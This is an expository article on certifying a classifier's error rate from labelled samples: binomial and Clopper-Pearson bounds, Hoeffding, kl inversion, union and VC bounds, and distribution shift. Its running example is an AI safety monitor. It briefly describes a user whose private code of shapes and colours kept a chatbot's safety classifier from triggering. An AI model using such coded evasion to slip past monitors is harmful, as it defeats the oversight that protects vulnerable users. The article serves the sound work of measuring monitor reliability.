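# Certifying a Classifier's Error Rate from Few Labelled Examples, and Whether the Certificate Survives a Change in the Data

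## What does it mean to certify a classifier's error rate?

A classifier is a rule that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail, tumour and healthy tissue, or harmful and harmless text. People who rely on a classifier want to know how often it will be wrong on inputs that nobody has checked. They cannot observe that rate, but they can count the classifier's errors on a limited set of examples whose correct class, or label, is already known. A certificate uses those errors to set an upper limit on the error rate on unchecked inputs, and the limit holds with a stated confidence.

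AI developers now use classifiers to monitor other AI systems. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, for instance, are language models that judge whether another model's output is safe, and developers can use their verdict to block the output or send it to a person. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) point out in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* that such monitors typically lack formal performance guarantees.

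Suppose one such monitor reads 1,000,000 outputs of an AI system, of which 1,000 are harmful. It flags 10,000 outputs, including 980 of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 980 | 9,020 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 989,980 | 990,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The monitor misses 20 of the 1,000 harmful outputs, or 2%, but nobody knows this figure. The operator can count the flags. However, a person has to read the outputs in either row to split them into harmful and harmless, and the operator can pay to have only a small fraction of them read.

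### Two error rates and a bound

Write x for an output, y for its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and h for the monitor, so that h(x) = 1 means that the monitor flags x. Examples (x, y) come from a probability distribution P. For the monitor, P is simple: pick one of the million outputs at random. The population error of h is the probability that it errs on a fresh example from P:

err(h, P) = Pr[h(x) ≠ y]

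The empirical error is the fraction of the n examples in a labelled sample S that h misclassifies. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, uses a weather example to show how the empirical error can differ from the population error. A rule that always forecasts a dry day might be wrong on 38 of 100 recorded days while its population error is 50%.

The assumption that the examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) connects the two rates. It means that each example comes from the same P, and that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of another. Langford calls independence the only unverifiable assumption in his framework, and all his results depend on it. His weather example satisfies it only roughly, and only if the recorded days are far apart.

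The prompts in test sets for AI systems are often not independent. Developers write many of them from a few templates, so a model tends to pass or fail a whole family of similar prompts together. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies the standard correction from survey statistics and calculates that 1,000 prompts, in families of 25 with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 290 independent ones.

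The monitor's operator is better placed, because the log already exists and a computer can pick entries from it at random. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) treats this same setting, in which people audit a fixed population of model outputs by random sampling, and separates what the labels alone establish from what the random draw adds. Say a reviewer checks 1,000 of the million outputs and finds that the monitor got every one right. The monitor could still be wrong on all the other 999,000, so the labels alone place the population error anywhere between 0 and 99.9%. The upper part of that range becomes hard to believe only because the 1,000 were picked at random.

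A certificate makes this precise. It is a rule U that turns the sample S and a chosen failure probability δ into a number, such that, whatever P may be,

Pr[err(h, P) ≤ U(S, δ)] ≥ 1 − δ

The bound is one-sided because an operator who fears missed harm has no use for a lower limit. Always setting U to 1 satisfies the inequality for every δ, but a bound of 1 or more is vacuous. The hard part is making U small while keeping the inequality true for every P.

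### What the failure probability refers to

In that inequality, the sample is random, while the monitor and its population error are fixed. With δ = 0.05, at most 5% of the samples the operator might have drawn give a limit that is too low. The monitor's true miss rate is 2%, so a limit of 4% is correct and a limit of 1% is false. The 5% is therefore not the chance that this particular monitor is worse than its certificate, though it is easy to misread it that way.

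Morey, Hoekstra and colleagues (2015), in *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals*, call the misreading the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy and illustrate it with a deliberately silly example. A procedure for estimating the mean of a continuous distribution draws two independent observations. If the first is larger, it reports the interval that contains all numbers; otherwise it reports an empty interval. The interval contains the mean exactly half the time, so this is a valid 50% procedure, yet anyone who sees the interval knows for certain whether the mean is inside. Useful certificates are far less perverse, but their guarantee also applies to the procedure rather than to any single certificate.

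An operator who wants a probability about this one monitor has to add a prior distribution, which describes how likely the various error rates were before anyone saw the sample. The result is then a Bayesian credible interval, as *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* explains, and it is only as reliable as the prior. Without a prior, δ is best understood as a limit on the fraction of certificates that are false in the long run. Someone who draws a fresh sample and issues a new certificate every week at δ = 0.05 should be prepared for two or three false ones a year, and will not know which ones they are.

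### Which error rate?

Total error is a poor target for a monitor because it can be lower for one that never flags anything than for a useful one. The monitor in the example misses 20 harmful outputs and raises 9,020 false alarms, a population error of 0.904%. A monitor that never flagged anything would miss all 1,000 harmful outputs, yet its error would be 0.1%, about one-ninth as high.

The operator cares about the false-negative rate (FNR), the share of harmful outputs that the monitor misses:

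FNR(h, P) = Pr[h(x) = 0 given y = 1] = 20 / 1,000 = 2%

Its complement, 98%, goes by the name of recall or sensitivity. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless outputs that the monitor flags, here 9,020 of 999,000, or about 0.9%. With p for the base rate, the share of harmful outputs among all outputs, total error is a weighted mix of the two:

err(h, P) = p · FNR + (1 − p) · FPR

At p = 0.001, misses contribute 0.002 percentage points to the total error of 0.904%, so a certificate on this monitor's total error is almost entirely a certificate on its false alarms.

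The term p · FNR is the joint probability that an output is harmful and the monitor misses it, here 20 in 1,000,000, or 0.002%. It always looks reassuring when harm is rare, and some people report it as the FNR. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited a mental-health chatbot called Ash; most of them work for the company that makes it. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found content about suicide or self-harm in six. The chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six, and the audit gives an upper 95% limit of 0.5% on what it calls the population-level false-negative rate. The denominator of that limit is all 600 conversations, so it bounds the joint probability that a conversation contains such content and the user gets no crisis resources. Only six cases provide evidence on the FNR itself. An automated judge that the team tested on the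 same 600 conversations also caught all six, and they report a 95% interval for its sensitivity from 54.1% to 100%, which is consistent with an FNR of nearly 46%.

Precision is another measure, the share of flags that are correct. Of the monitor's 10,000 flags, 980 are correct, so its precision is 9.8%. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the same monitor with the same FNR and FPR would have a precision of about 99%. *SITO* (2026) tests a commercial text-safety service in English, Ukrainian and the mixed speech Surzhyk. It recomputes precision for assumed harm rates of 1%, 5% and 10%, because precision on a balanced set is a poor guide to the wrong flags a moderator will see.

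A certificate on one of these rates does not carry over to another. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) describes software that uses video to confirm whether a surgeon has reached the critical view of safety, an anatomical check in gallbladder removal. The certified rule limits how often the software confirms a video that does not show a sufficient view. Per 100 test videos, it still gave 5.0 confirmations, of which 2.3 were false, because that proportion depends mostly on factors other than the certified rate. The share of false confirmations could not be certified directly because no threshold could meet even a 30% limit on the development data.

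### What the operator wants, and what labels cost

A useful certificate would be "with 95% confidence, this monitor misses at most 5% of harmful outputs." To support it, the operator needs labels on harmful outputs, including ones the monitor did not flag. Reviewers already read the flagged outputs, but those labels measure only the monitor's precision, not how many harmful outputs it misses. The 20 missed outputs are among 990,000 unflagged ones, about one in 49,500. Human moderation has the same problem. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) reports that moderators on the social network Bluesky usually see only posts that somebody has reported or that have otherwise surfaced, so harmful content can stay unlabelled unless a user complains.

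The price of a label varies widely. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled TikTok comments for hate speech at about 8.3 cents each. At that price, labelling the monitor's whole log would cost 83,000 dollars. Some judgements need experts, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to 500 dollars an hour for oncologists. At that rate, labelling the log at one output a minute would cost more than 8 million dollars.

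Only one output per thousand in the log is harmful, so finding a harmful example by random sampling takes about a thousand labels. That costs about 83 dollars at the crowd workers' price and more than 8,000 dollars at the oncologists'. A random sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about ten harmful ones, and probably none of the 20 that the monitor missed.

Language models label far more cheaply, at about a tenth of a cent per comment in the TikTok study. In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) report that switching to language models cut the operational cost of measuring violations at Pinterest more than tenfold. They also calculate that if 0.1% of content violates a policy and the labelling model wrongly marks 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it reports are false. The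 monitor's log has the same base rate, so a labelling model with that error rate would mark about 999 harmless outputs as harmful, alongside the 1,000 that are. A certificate based on such labels bounds how often the monitor disagrees with the labelling model, which may differ greatly from how often the monitor misses harm.

Human labels can also be wrong. The Bluesky annotators disagreed substantially about which posts were rude or intolerant. The mathematics of certificates mostly assumes that the labels are correct, and changing δ does not correct for labels that are wrong.

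### Why an observed rate can mislead

Suppose now that the labels are right and the monitor caught all 100 harmful outputs in the sample. Its FNR may still be well above zero for three reasons, which call for different remedies.

One is chance. A monitor with an FNR of 2% catches all of 100 randomly chosen harmful outputs about 13% of the time (0.98 to the power 100), and all of 20 about 67% of the time. Kaur makes the same calculation for safety benchmarks: a model that produces something harmful once in a thousand prompts will produce nothing harmful on a 520-prompt benchmark 59% of the time. More labels reduce this problem, and exact binomial bounds measure the uncertainty that remains.

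Another is that the operator may have used the same 100 outputs to choose the monitor. Langford distinguishes two kinds of certificate on this basis. Test bounds use examples that played no part in choosing the classifier, so whoever chooses it must commit before seeing them. Train bounds use the same examples for both purposes, and must be looser to account for this. If fifty candidate monitors each have a true FNR of 5% and their misses are independent, any one of them has about a 0.6% chance of catching all 100 outputs. But there is about a 26% chance that at least one of them will, and the operator will deploy that one. In the extreme case, a monitor could memorise the sample and flag only the harmful outputs in it. Its empirical error would be zero, but it would miss nearly all other harmful outputs.

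The last reason, which applies at any sample size, is that the labels come from a test distribution P, but the monitor will work on a deployment distribution Q, which may differ from P. Stamatis and colleagues describe a user who set up a private code in which shapes and colours stood for self-harm and its urgency. When the user later wrote only in the code, Ash's safety classifier did not trigger. Suppose the monitor's 20 misses are all of one such kind, and it misses every output of that kind. Then that kind makes up 2% of harmful outputs today. If it grows to half of them next month, the FNR will rise from 2% to 50% even though the monitor has not changed.

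Kaur makes the general point that a test with no failures places no upper limit on the failure rate in deployment unless one assumes something about how Q relates to P, because the failures may all lie in a region where inputs from P almost never fall and inputs from Q nearly always do. The concern is also practical. Kaur found that the prompts in two well-known safety benchmarks were more than three times as similar to one another as to a sample of 9,089 real user queries, although those queries were ordinary traffic and may be weak evidence about deliberate attacks.

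The failure probability δ does not cover any of this. It accounts for chance in the draw from P, and for the choice of classifier only if the proof behind the bound allowed for that choice. Lamb and colleagues therefore limit each certificate for an AI judge to one fixed generator, meaning that the monitored model's weights, decoding settings, system prompt and mix of user prompts all stay the same. When any of these changes, they require a new labelled sample and a new calculation.

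## What does a held-out sample prove about a fixed classifier?

Suppose the operator has chosen a monitor and will not change it. A reviewer then labels n outputs picked at random from the log and counts k errors by the monitor. Because the sample played no part in choosing the monitor, the operator can turn k into a certificate with little more than the probability calculations used for coin tosses.

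### From a count of errors to a limit

Write θ for the monitor's population error, err(h, P). Each labelled output is like the toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability θ, whatever goes on inside the monitor. The tosses are independent, so the number of errors follows a binomial distribution, and the probability of k or fewer errors is

Bin(n, k, θ) = Σ (j = 0 to k) C(n, j) · θ^j · (1 − θ)^(n − j)

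where C(n, j) is the number of ways to pick j of the n outputs. This probability falls as θ rises, since a worse monitor is less likely to make so few errors. The certificate that Langford calls the test set bound is the largest error rate at which a count of k or fewer still has probability at least δ:

U(k) = max{θ : Bin(n, k, θ) ≥ δ}

For a fixed true θ, the limit is false only if the reviewer's count k satisfies Bin(n, k, θ) < δ. Let k* be the largest such count. The limit is then false only when the monitor makes k* or fewer errors, which has probability Bin(n, k*, θ) < δ. The argument works for any θ, so the certificate holds for every P.

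The bound is only slightly conservative, and Langford describes it as essentially perfectly tight once the true error is large enough. With n = 300 and δ = 0.05, a monitor with a population error of 1% gets a false certificate in 4.9% of samples. The example monitor has a population error of 0.904% and never gets a false certificate, because even a sample with no errors gives a limit of 0.99%.

Clopper and Pearson published the two-sided version in 1934, and statisticians now use their name for the upper limit as well. The two-sided interval allows δ/2 for each end, so the upper end of an exact 95% interval from a statistics package holds with 97.5% confidence. For three errors in 300, that upper end is 2.9%, while the one-sided 95% limit is 2.6%. Software can compute the one-sided limit as the 1 − δ quantile of Beta(k + 1, n − k).

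### Approximations and the Chernoff argument

With no errors, the binomial tail is just (1 − θ)^n. Since 1 − θ is at most exp(−θ), the limit is at most ln(1/δ)/n, or about 3/n at 95% confidence. Langford gives two more approximations, which hold for any count. With θ̂ = k/n for the empirical error and L = ln(1/δ)/n, they are

U(k) ≤ θ̂ + √(L/2)

U(k) ≤ θ̂ + √(2θ̂L) + 2L

The formula with √(L/2) is Hoeffding's inequality, a standard tool in learning theory. Both formulas follow from a sharper bound based on an argument of Chernoff's.

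Let K be the random number of errors and suppose θ̂ is below θ. For any λ > 0, K is at most k exactly when exp(−λK) is at least exp(−λk). Markov's inequality says that a non-negative variable reaches a value a with probability at most its mean divided by a. So

Pr[K ≤ k] ≤ exp(λk) · E[exp(−λK)] = exp(λk) · (1 − θ + θ · exp(−λ))^n

where the last step uses the independence of the n outputs. The right-hand side is smallest when exp(λ) = θ(1 − θ̂) / (θ̂(1 − θ)). Substituting that value gives

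Bin(n, k, θ) ≤ exp(−n · kl(θ̂ ‖ θ))

kl(θ̂ ‖ θ) = θ̂ · ln(θ̂/θ) + (1 − θ̂) · ln((1 − θ̂)/(1 − θ))

kl(θ̂ ‖ θ) is the relative entropy between two coins that land heads with probabilities θ̂ and θ. It is zero when θ equals θ̂ and grows as θ moves away from θ̂. The certificate is the largest θ for which kl(θ̂ ‖ θ) is at most ln(1/δ)/n, which a computer finds by trial and error in a few steps. This method, called kl inversion, gives a slightly looser bound than the exact binomial limit, but it also applies where the exact limit does not, including in the PAC-Bayes bounds treated later.

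### Why the gap closes faster near zero error

An error indicator Z equals 1 if the monitor errs on an output and 0 if it does not. Since Z² = Z, an indicator with mean t has variance t − t², or t(1 − t). This is never more than t, so a monitor that rarely errs also has an error count that varies little from sample to sample. The same variance appears inside the relative entropy, which one can rewrite as an integral:

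kl(θ̂ ‖ θ) = ∫ (t − θ̂) / (t(1 − t)) dt, with t running from θ̂ to θ

Langford's two approximations come from replacing the variance in the denominator with something larger and simpler. A variance of this kind is never more than 1/4. Putting 1/4 in the denominator gives kl ≥ 2(θ − θ̂)², and hence Hoeffding's gap of √(L/2), which is the same however few errors the reviewer finds. The variance is also at most θ everywhere between θ̂ and θ. Putting θ in the denominator gives kl ≥ (θ − θ̂)²/(2θ), so that

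θ − θ̂ ≤ √(2θL)

Here θ appears on both sides of the inequality. If θ̂ = 0, dividing by √θ and squaring gives θ ≤ 2L, which shrinks as 1/n. If θ̂ stays at 10%, for example, as the sample grows, the right-hand side shrinks only as 1/√n. Solving for θ in general gives the formula with both a √(2θ̂L) term and a 2L term.

When the reviewer finds no errors, going from 300 labels to 1,200 cuts the exact 95% upper limit on the error rate from 1.0% to 0.25%, a factor of four. When a tenth of the labels are errors, the same increase cuts the gap between the empirical error and the limit from 3.3 percentage points to 1.5, a little more than a factor of two. The gap shrinks faster when errors are rare because the variance of an error indicator is at most its mean, which is also the starting point for every fast rate for learned classifiers.

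### Three errors in 300

A random sample of 300 outputs from the example log contains 2.7 monitor errors on average, so three is a typical count. The table gives upper limits at 95% confidence for three errors and for two other counts. The last row is the Wald limit, the textbook normal approximation θ̂ + 1.645 · √(θ̂(1 − θ̂)/n).

| Upper limit, n = 300 | 0 errors | 3 errors | 30 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
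| Exact binomial | 0.99% | 2.6% | 13.3% |
| kl inversion | 0.99% | 3.1% | 14.8% |
| θ̂ + √(2θ̂L) + 2L | 2.0% | 4.4% | 16.5% |
| Hoeffding | 7.1% | 8.1% | 17.1% |
| Normal approximation | 0% | 1.9% | 12.8% |

Hoeffding's limit is about three times the exact limit when the sample contains three errors, and about seven times when it contains none. In both cases, an operator who needs to show an error rate below 5% could do so with the exact limit but not with Hoeffding's. An operator with a computer has no reason to use the looser limit.

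The normal approximation has the opposite fault, in that it can set the limit too low. Its unrounded limit for three errors is 1.94%, but a monitor with that population error makes three or fewer errors in about 16% of samples of this size, so the sample does not rule it out at the 5% level. For a monitor whose population error is exactly 1%, the approximate limit falls below 1% whenever the sample contains at most one error. That happens about 20% of the time, four times as often as the stated δ allows.

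The exact calculation matters less when errors are common. Langford's weather rule was wrong on 38 of 100 days. At 90% confidence, the two-sided Hoeffding interval for its true error runs from 26% to 50%, and the exact interval from 30% to 47%. If the true error were 50%, as Langford suggests it might be, the exact interval would be one of those that miss it. With that error rate, 38 or fewer errors in 100 independent predictions would occur about 1% of the time.

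### Error bars in practice

Many people still compute error bars from the normal approximation. Langford trained a decision tree on each of 13 standard data sets and compared exact limits on held-out examples with the common rule of two standard deviations either side of the mean. Some of the rule's intervals extended below 0 or above 1, and the interval had zero width when a tree made no test errors. Kääriäinen and Langford (2005), in *A Comparison of Tight Generalization Error Bounds*, criticize reports of "1.00 ± 0.0" accuracy as overconfident.

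Twenty years later, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, made the same complaint about evaluations of language models. The approximation relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent values are nearly normal, and they argue that specialised benchmarks with tens or hundreds of questions are too small for it. They simulated 100 models, with true accuracies spread uniformly between 0 and 1, and gave each one 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 data sets. They repeated this five times and measured each kind of interval's coverage, which is how often it contained the true accuracy.

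At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and at smaller sizes they did worse. Bootstrap intervals, which resample the observed data, also contained it less than 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian credible interval with a uniform prior instead, and they consider Clopper-Pearson intervals too wide. The Wilson interval uses the variance at each candidate accuracy instead of at the observed one, so it does not shrink to zero width when every answer is right.

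They agree with the objection that the normal approximation is good enough when its assumptions hold, but reply that nobody can say in advance how large a sample this requires, and that the alternatives are as easy to compute and do no worse on large samples.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) confirms the main complaint of Bowyer and colleagues but disagrees with them about how to compare two models on the same questions. In its simulations, which used up to 100 items and true pass rates from 2% to 98%, average coverage was 82.6% for the normal approximation, 95.3% for Wilson and 97.6% for Clopper-Pearson. For comparing two models, an older interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian method (91.7% against 89.0%) and ran much faster.

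Both papers recommend the Wilson interval for a single rate, which is sensible for a benchmark table. It is the wrong choice for a certificate, which has to hold for every P and not just on average over many. In the worst of Arawjo's settings, coverage was 16.6% for the normal approximation, 90.8% for Wilson and 95.0% for Clopper-Pearson. *A Comprehensive Comparison of the Wald, Wilson, and adjusted Wilson Confidence Intervals* (2025) also found that the 95% Wilson interval had less than 95% coverage in at least a fifth of the combinations of sample size and true proportion it checked.

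The operator also gains little by giving up the guarantee. With 300 outputs, the one-sided 95% Wilson limit is 2.5% for three errors and 0.89% for none, compared with exact limits of 2.6% and 0.99%. A monitor with a population error of 0.89% makes no errors in 6.8% of such samples, so the Wilson limit does not quite guarantee 95% confidence.

### Graded losses

Because some mistakes are worse than others, an operator might score each output from 0 (handled correctly) to 1 (a missed output of the most dangerous kind) and ask for a limit on the average score. The exact binomial limit does not apply, because the scores are no longer restricted to 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality and the kl inversion still hold for independent scores between 0 and 1, but neither accounts for how much the scores vary.

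Bennett's inequality does. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true mean exceeds the sample mean by at most

√(2 · Var · ln(1/δ) / n) + ln(1/δ) / (3n)

The difficulty is that nobody knows the variance Var. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replace it with the sample variance V, and prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

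√(2 · V · ln(2/δ) / n) + 7 · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Their proof first shows that, except with probability δ, the true standard deviation exceeds its estimate √V by at most √(2 · ln(1/δ)/(n − 1)). They then substitute this bound into Bennett's inequality and give each step half of δ, which is why ln(2/δ) replaces ln(1/δ). The uncertainty about the variance adds 2 to the factor of 1/3 in the last term, making it 7/3.

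This empirical Bernstein bound works well when the scores vary little and the sample is fairly large. For scores with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.03, 3,000 outputs give a limit of 0.0144 on the true mean, compared with 0.0151 from the kl inversion and 0.0323 from Hoeffding. With only 300 outputs, the last term alone is 0.029, which brings the empirical Bernstein limit to 0.043, looser than the kl inversion's 0.031. For plain right-or-wrong errors, the exact binomial limit is still the tightest of these. With three errors in 300, the empirical Bernstein bound gives 5.4%.

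### What breaks the guarantee

Except for the approximate ones, these limits are theorems, so they can fail more often than δ only if one of their assumptions is false. The assumption that most often fails is that the labelled examples are independent. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested a small mathematics model on sets of 100 school problems. The standard deviation of the score across sets was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 different templates, and 9.2 points when they came from ten templates with ten variants each. Intervals that assumed independence were about as wide in both cases, and with ten templates the nominal 95% intervals covered the true score only 51% of the time. An exact binomial limit would not have helped, because it also assumes independence.

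The usual correction, which Kaur applied to red-team prompts, divides the number of examples by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the size of each group and c is the correlation within it. Qiu estimated c at about 0.74 from separate templates, so 100 problems in groups of ten are equivalent to about 13 independent ones. Widening the intervals to match brought coverage back to between 93% and 98%. Resampling whole templates from the test set itself gave only 85% coverage, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates differ.

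Intervals need a further adjustment when there are few groups. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, simulated texts from 20 authors with about 30 texts each. Correcting the sample size alone gave 93.0% coverage, and also allowing for the small number of authors raised it to 94.7%. Accounting for grouping can change an interval far more than switching formulas does. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), resampling whole groups of trials gave intervals a median of 4.1 times as wide as Wilson intervals that treated the trials as independent.

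These corrections depend on an estimated correlation, so they do not give a strict certificate. Counting groups instead of outputs is one way to keep the guarantee. Suppose the operator draws 30 conversations at random, each with ten outputs, and the monitor makes no errors on any of them. The share of errors in each conversation is a score between 0 and 1, and the 30 scores are independent, so the kl inversion applies with n = 30 and gives a limit of 9.5%. Three hundred independent outputs would have given 1.0%, but the operator cannot claim that figure without knowing that errors do not cluster within conversations. In the extreme case, the ten outputs in a conversation are exact duplicates and provide only as much information as one output.

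A certificate also covers only the population that the sample came from. *New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of benchmark questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. The ordinary interval around an average score suits the wider population and is too wide for the fixed set. Some pairs of models in NIST's data may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the wider population. The monitor's operator therefore can't use 300 prompts written by the safety team to certify anything about the log unless the prompts are in effect a random draw from it.

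Wrong labels raise the limit on the error rate. Whenever the monitor errs, either it disagrees with the recorded label or the recorded label is wrong. So if reviewers mislabel at most 1% of outputs, the population error rate is at most the certified limit plus one percentage point. A sample of 300 with no apparent errors then certifies an error rate of at most 2.0%, and more labels from the same reviewers cannot bring the limit below 1%.

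When a language model supplies the labels, the operator does not know the mislabelling rate, and a high agreement score with human reviewers cannot replace it. Arawjo simulated researchers comparing two systems using a model's ratings on a five-point scale. For several common measures of agreement, the risk of a false finding was highest when agreement with humans was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range often called almost perfect. With binary labels, higher agreement lowered the risk but did not remove it. Arawjo proposes collecting at least 15 human labels on a random subset and using them to estimate and subtract the model's bias.

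Finally, the operator must settle on the monitor before looking at the sample. If the operator looks at the errors, adjusts the flagging threshold and recomputes the limit on the same 300 outputs, the new count no longer follows a binomial distribution with the new monitor's error rate. Similarly, someone who draws ten fresh samples and reports only the lowest of the ten limits can get a false certificate up to 40% of the time at δ = 0.05.

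Cross-validation breaks the order less obviously. It splits the data into parts, trains a classifier on all but one part, tests it on the part left out, and repeats this for each part. Kääriäinen and Langford object to the error bars that people put on the average result. The runs share training data, so they are not independent. The classifier used in the end is also usually a new one trained on all the data, and in general nothing guarantees that its error rate is close to those of the classifiers tested.

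## What does it cost to choose the classifier with the same data?

Suppose the operator has 2,000 labelled outputs and 1,000 candidate monitors, perhaps one language model with 1,000 different prompts. The operator runs every candidate on all 2,000 outputs and deploys the one with the fewest errors. Its error count is the lowest of 1,000, so the binomial distribution does not describe it and the exact limit does not apply.

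In an extreme case, every candidate has a population error of 5% and their errors are independent. Each makes 100 errors on average, but the luckiest of 1,000 candidates typically makes only about 70. The exact 95% limit for 70 errors in 2,000 examples is 4.3%, which is false because the population error is 5%. For any one candidate, the limit is false only about 4% of the time, within the 5% that a 95% limit allows. But on a typical sample around 40 of the 1,000 candidates have a false limit, and the candidate with the fewest errors is one of them.

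### A limit for every candidate at once

Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David (2014) explain the problem in *Understanding Machine Learning* using misleading samples. Each bad classifier looks good by chance on a small set of samples. An operator who names one classifier in advance can be misled only by a sample in that classifier's set, but an operator who chooses after seeing the sample can be misled by a sample in any of the sets.

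The union bound corrects for this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. H denotes the hypothesis class, here the 1,000 candidates, and |H| is its size. If each candidate's limit has a failure probability of δ/|H|, the probability that at least one limit is false is at most δ. The operator can then pick a candidate in any way, and its limit still holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The candidates' errors need not be independent.

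Write êrr(h, S) for the empirical error. With Hoeffding's inequality, the result is that with probability at least 1 − δ, every h in H satisfies

err(h, P) ≤ êrr(h, S) + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

At 95% confidence and n = 2,000, the margin is 2.7 percentage points for one fixed monitor and 5.0 for a monitor selected from 1,000 candidates. If the selected monitor makes no errors, the limit is ln(|H|/δ)/n, or about 0.5%, compared with 0.15% for a fixed monitor. The operator can also use δ/|H| in place of δ in the exact binomial formula. In the extreme case above, this raises the limit for 70 errors from 4.3% to 5.4%, and the true error rate is within the higher limit.

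The same correction works for the false-negative rate (FNR). If fifty candidates are tested on 100 harmful outputs and one catches them all, the upper limit on its FNR is 6.7%, compared with 3.0% for a monitor chosen before the test.

The margin depends on |H| only through its logarithm, so a million candidates would raise the margin only from 5.0 points to 6.5. But finite classes can be much larger. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David mention the class of all predictors that a C++ program of at most a billion bits can implement. The logarithm of its size is about 700 million, so limiting the error rate to 1% would take about 70 billion labelled examples without an error.

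The operator could instead choose with half of the labels and certify with the other half. The margin would then be 3.9 points, smaller than 5.0 despite using half the data. Under these formulas, an even split gives the smaller margin whenever there are more than 1/δ candidates, which is 20 at 95% confidence. However, the operator would be choosing with only 1,000 labels and may pick a worse monitor. Langford notes that for some combinations of learning algorithm and problem, training on the examples set aside for testing would have cut the population error from 50% to zero. When he compared the approaches on decision trees, a bound computed from all the data sometimes beat an 80/20 split on the smaller data sets.

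### Unequal shares of the failure probability

Nothing requires the candidates to share δ equally. In the version that Langford calls the Occam's Razor bound, the operator gives each candidate a weight π(h) before seeing the sample. The weights sum to at most 1, and each candidate gets a failure probability of δπ(h). The union bound still adds up to δ, and ln(1/π(h)) takes the place of ln|H|:

err(h, P) ≤ êrr(h, S) + √((ln(1/π(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

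Suppose the operator expects the vendor's default prompt to win, gives it half of the weight and divides the rest among the other 999. The default's margin falls from 5.0 points to 3.0, while the margin for each of the others rises only to 5.1, so a wrong guess widens the margin very little. The operator can also spread the weight over an infinite list of classifiers, for example by giving less to those with longer descriptions.

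Langford proves that nobody can improve much on this bound using only the sample size, δ, the weights and the error counts. His proof uses a problem where each classifier reads its own feature and the features are independent given the label. The error rate of some classifier then reaches or exceeds its limit with probability at least δ − δ², or 4.75% for δ = 5%. Real candidates are usually more closely related. If all 1,000 prompts produced identical verdicts, the operator would in effect have one monitor, and the fixed-monitor limit would be correct. Bounds based on VC dimension or Rademacher complexity take such overlap into account.

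### Infinitely many candidates

Many monitors score each output and flag those at or above a threshold. There are infinitely many possible thresholds, so ln|H| is infinite, but on 2,000 outputs with distinct scores, these thresholds produce only 2,001 different patterns of flags.

The growth function Π(n) is the largest number of patterns that a class can produce on n inputs. A class shatters a set of inputs if it produces every possible pattern on it, and its VC (Vapnik-Chervonenkis) dimension d is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1, because no threshold can flag the lower of two scores without also flagging the higher. Mohri's *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets* gives the VC dimension of intervals on a line as 2 and of hyperplanes in D dimensions as D + 1. The number of adjustable parameters can be a poor guide to VC dimension, which is infinite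 for sine curves with one adjustable frequency.

Sauer's lemma limits the growth function to (en/d)^d once n is at least d. The number of patterns therefore grows only polynomially if d is finite, and is 2^n for every n otherwise. With probability at least 1 − δ, every h in the class satisfies

err(h, P) ≤ êrr(h, S) + √(2d · ln(en/d) / n) + √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

For d = 50 and n = 2,000, this margin is 51 points, partly because of slack in the proof. Leboeuf, LeBlanc and Marchand (2021), in *Improving Generalization Bounds for VC Classes Using the Hypergeometric Tail Inversion*, compare several bounds at the same n and δ for a dimension of 50, which they consider about right for a medium-sized decision tree. For a classifier with no errors, Vapnik's standard bound gives a limit of 37.0% and their own gives 16.5%. They also examine a bound whose penalty shrinks as √(d/n), without the logarithm.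 Its constants are so large that it beats Vapnik's only when n exceeds roughly 10^335 times d.

### Global Rademacher complexity

VC dimension allows for the worst possible set of inputs. Rademacher complexity uses the inputs that actually occur. Code the verdicts as h(x) = +1 for a flag and −1 for no flag, and let σ₁, …, σₙ be independent signs, each +1 or −1 with probability 1/2. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H on the sample is

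R̂(H) = E_σ [ sup over h in H of (1/n) · Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

where the average is over the signs, with the inputs held fixed. The Rademacher complexity Rₙ(H) is the average of R̂(H) over samples of size n. Definitions vary: Bartlett and Mendelson (2002), in *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities*, use 2/n in place of 1/n and take the absolute value of the sum, so their figures are at least twice as large.

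We can treat the signs as labels chosen by coin tosses. A classifier that matches a fraction a of these labels scores 2a − 1. The complexity is 0 for a single classifier, because it matches half the labels on average, and 1 for a class that can match every possible sequence of labels.

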